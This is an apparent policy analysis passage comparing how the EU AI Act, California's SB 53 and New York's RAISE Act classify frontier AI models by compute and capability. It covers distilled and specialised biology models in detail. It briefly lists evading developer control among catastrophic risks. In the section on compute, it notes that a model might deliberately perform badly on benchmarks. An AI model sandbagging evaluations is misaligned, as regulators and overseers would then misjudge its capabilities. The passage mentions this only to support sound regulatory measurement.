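A developer whose model is above the threshold can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. It can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

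### One risk at a time

After this general test, developers have to look at each danger separately. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the code as an adequate voluntary way to comply, with a safety chapter relevant only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter names four risks that every company signing it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company works out how harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with limits it set beforehand. A company must therefore test for biological risks even if its hacking results are reassuring.

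The Code lets companies apply evidence about one model to another, one risk at a time. A company can skip independent outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference between the models that would increase the risk. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks.

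This is close to the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it has the same weakness, because two models can get equal scores even when one is far more skilled in the risky domain. The requirement to consider other known differences helps only if the company has noticed them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains must produce general output, adapt to a wide range of tasks, and be trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations of compute. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

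New York's RAISE Act originally took a different approach (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Lawmakers then brought it much closer to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

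| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | No separate rule | Covered if distillation cost over $5 million | Rule removed |
| "Large" developers | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total | Annual revenue over $500 million |
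| Status in December 2026 | In force | Superseded | Not yet in effect |

Both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the thresholds as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The listed causes are helping to make or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. A model could contribute to a weapon just by giving good advice, but the other two causes involve a model acting with little or no supervision, which is closer to general agentic capability than anything in the compute test.

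An earlier version of the California bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Lawmakers merged that definition with the one for catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also excluded risks from information that a model outputs in much the same form as it appears in a public source. A high score on a test of published virology facts would therefore be weak evidence of the kind of risk the law covers.

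Illinois now has a frontier AI law too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These state laws may not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### A specialised biology model

Suppose a company trains a protein-design model with 10²⁴ operations, and the model becomes very good at designing harmful proteins. In the EU, it wouldn't count as general-purpose, because it doesn't generate language and can do only a narrow set of tasks. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose. Training the model with ten thousand times as much compute wouldn't change its status in the EU. In California and New York, the model would meet neither the generality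 requirement nor the compute threshold.

A small chat model trained on little besides virology is harder to classify. With 5 × 10²³ operations, it meets the EU's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, but like the transcription model, it doesn't count as one if virology is all it can do. If it can do enough other things to count, the Commission could consider designating it. The Commission would then have to decide whether the model must match the best models broadly or only in one dangerous field, because the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't settle this.

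Lawmakers could close much of this gap with a separate threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### A small model distilled from a large one

A small "student" model can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests, because it also benefits from the compute used to train its "teacher", the large model whose outputs it imitates. The EU guidelines leave out the teacher's training compute but include the compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards most of that data.

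Training a student model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so generating those 2 trillion tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher model takes another 2 × 10²⁴.

| Where the student's training data comes from | Operations that count in the EU |
|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs that are publicly available | 2.4 × 10²³ |
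| Private outputs, all of them used | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Private outputs, only the best tenth used | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

The student is the same size and learns from the same number of tokens each time, but the Act presumes systemic risk only in the last case. This makes some sense, because carefully selected data would probably produce a better student. But whether the data is public is no indication of how capable the student is.

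The EU has other ways to regulate the student. The student can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model. It also has systemic risk if it really does match the most advanced models, regardless of its compute. If the teacher's developer also trained the student, the Commission might treat the student as a further stage of the same model, as its guidelines do for later development by the same company. It is unclear how this fits with leaving out the teacher's compute.

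Neither California's law nor New York's would cover the student model, because its compute count is at most a fifth of their threshold. The rule that New York removed might have covered it, but only if the distillation had cost more than $5 million. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

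| Model | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Missed, because it isn't general | Missed, for the same reason and for too little compute |
| Small virology chat model | Possible designation, if it is general enough | Missed, for too little compute |
| Distilled student | Caught if its counted compute passes 10²⁵ or its capabilities match the leaders' | Missed, for too little compute |
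| Frontier model that its own developer trains further on virology | Caught, as the same model | Caught, with the extra compute added to the count |

Under the EU guidelines, a different company that trains a model further is generally responsible for the new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than specialised training may need to add a dangerous skill. In a study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) recommend experiments to check how well measures such as compute predict changes in a model's behaviour.

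### The case for compute, and its limits

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it gives earlier warning than a capability test can. Developers allocate compute before a large training run, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists. They are expected to estimate the total in advance and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

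Compute is also easy to estimate, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. The estimate doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks, and a model can't lower it by refusing to answer or deliberately doing badly. A compute threshold, like a company's general trigger for new tests, can be rough as long as there is a way to catch the exceptions. The EU can catch them through its power to designate models, but the two American states have no way to do so.

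The most serious objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then in a little over two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵. A model with the same dangerous abilities could then fall below all three laws' thresholds.

Yet regulators also have a reason to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, far more than could be called "the most advanced". The EU's definition is relative to the leading models, so its threshold should rise as they use more compute. California's law addresses fixed harms, and more efficient training lets models become dangerous with less compute, which is a reason to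 lower a threshold over time. The EU also wants its threshold to predict serious harm, so the same reason applies to it, and no single number can serve both purposes for long.

Training compute also doesn't capture improvements that come after training. Reinforcement learning counts towards the total, but a small amount of it may add a lot of skill. Better tools and larger token budgets often don't count, though a larger token budget alone greatly lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's estimated cyber time horizon.

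One alternative is to measure capability directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining benchmark scores with weights from principal component analysis. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score passed a threshold based on a reference model, and experts would update the method every six months. This would catch a distilled student model that a compute threshold would miss. But the example benchmarks are question sets in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and none involves a long task, so a law based on them would still use breadth as a proxy for agency.

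The Commission seems likely to revise its compute threshold before it revises its criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 prioritized a review of the threshold and postponed work on the criteria.
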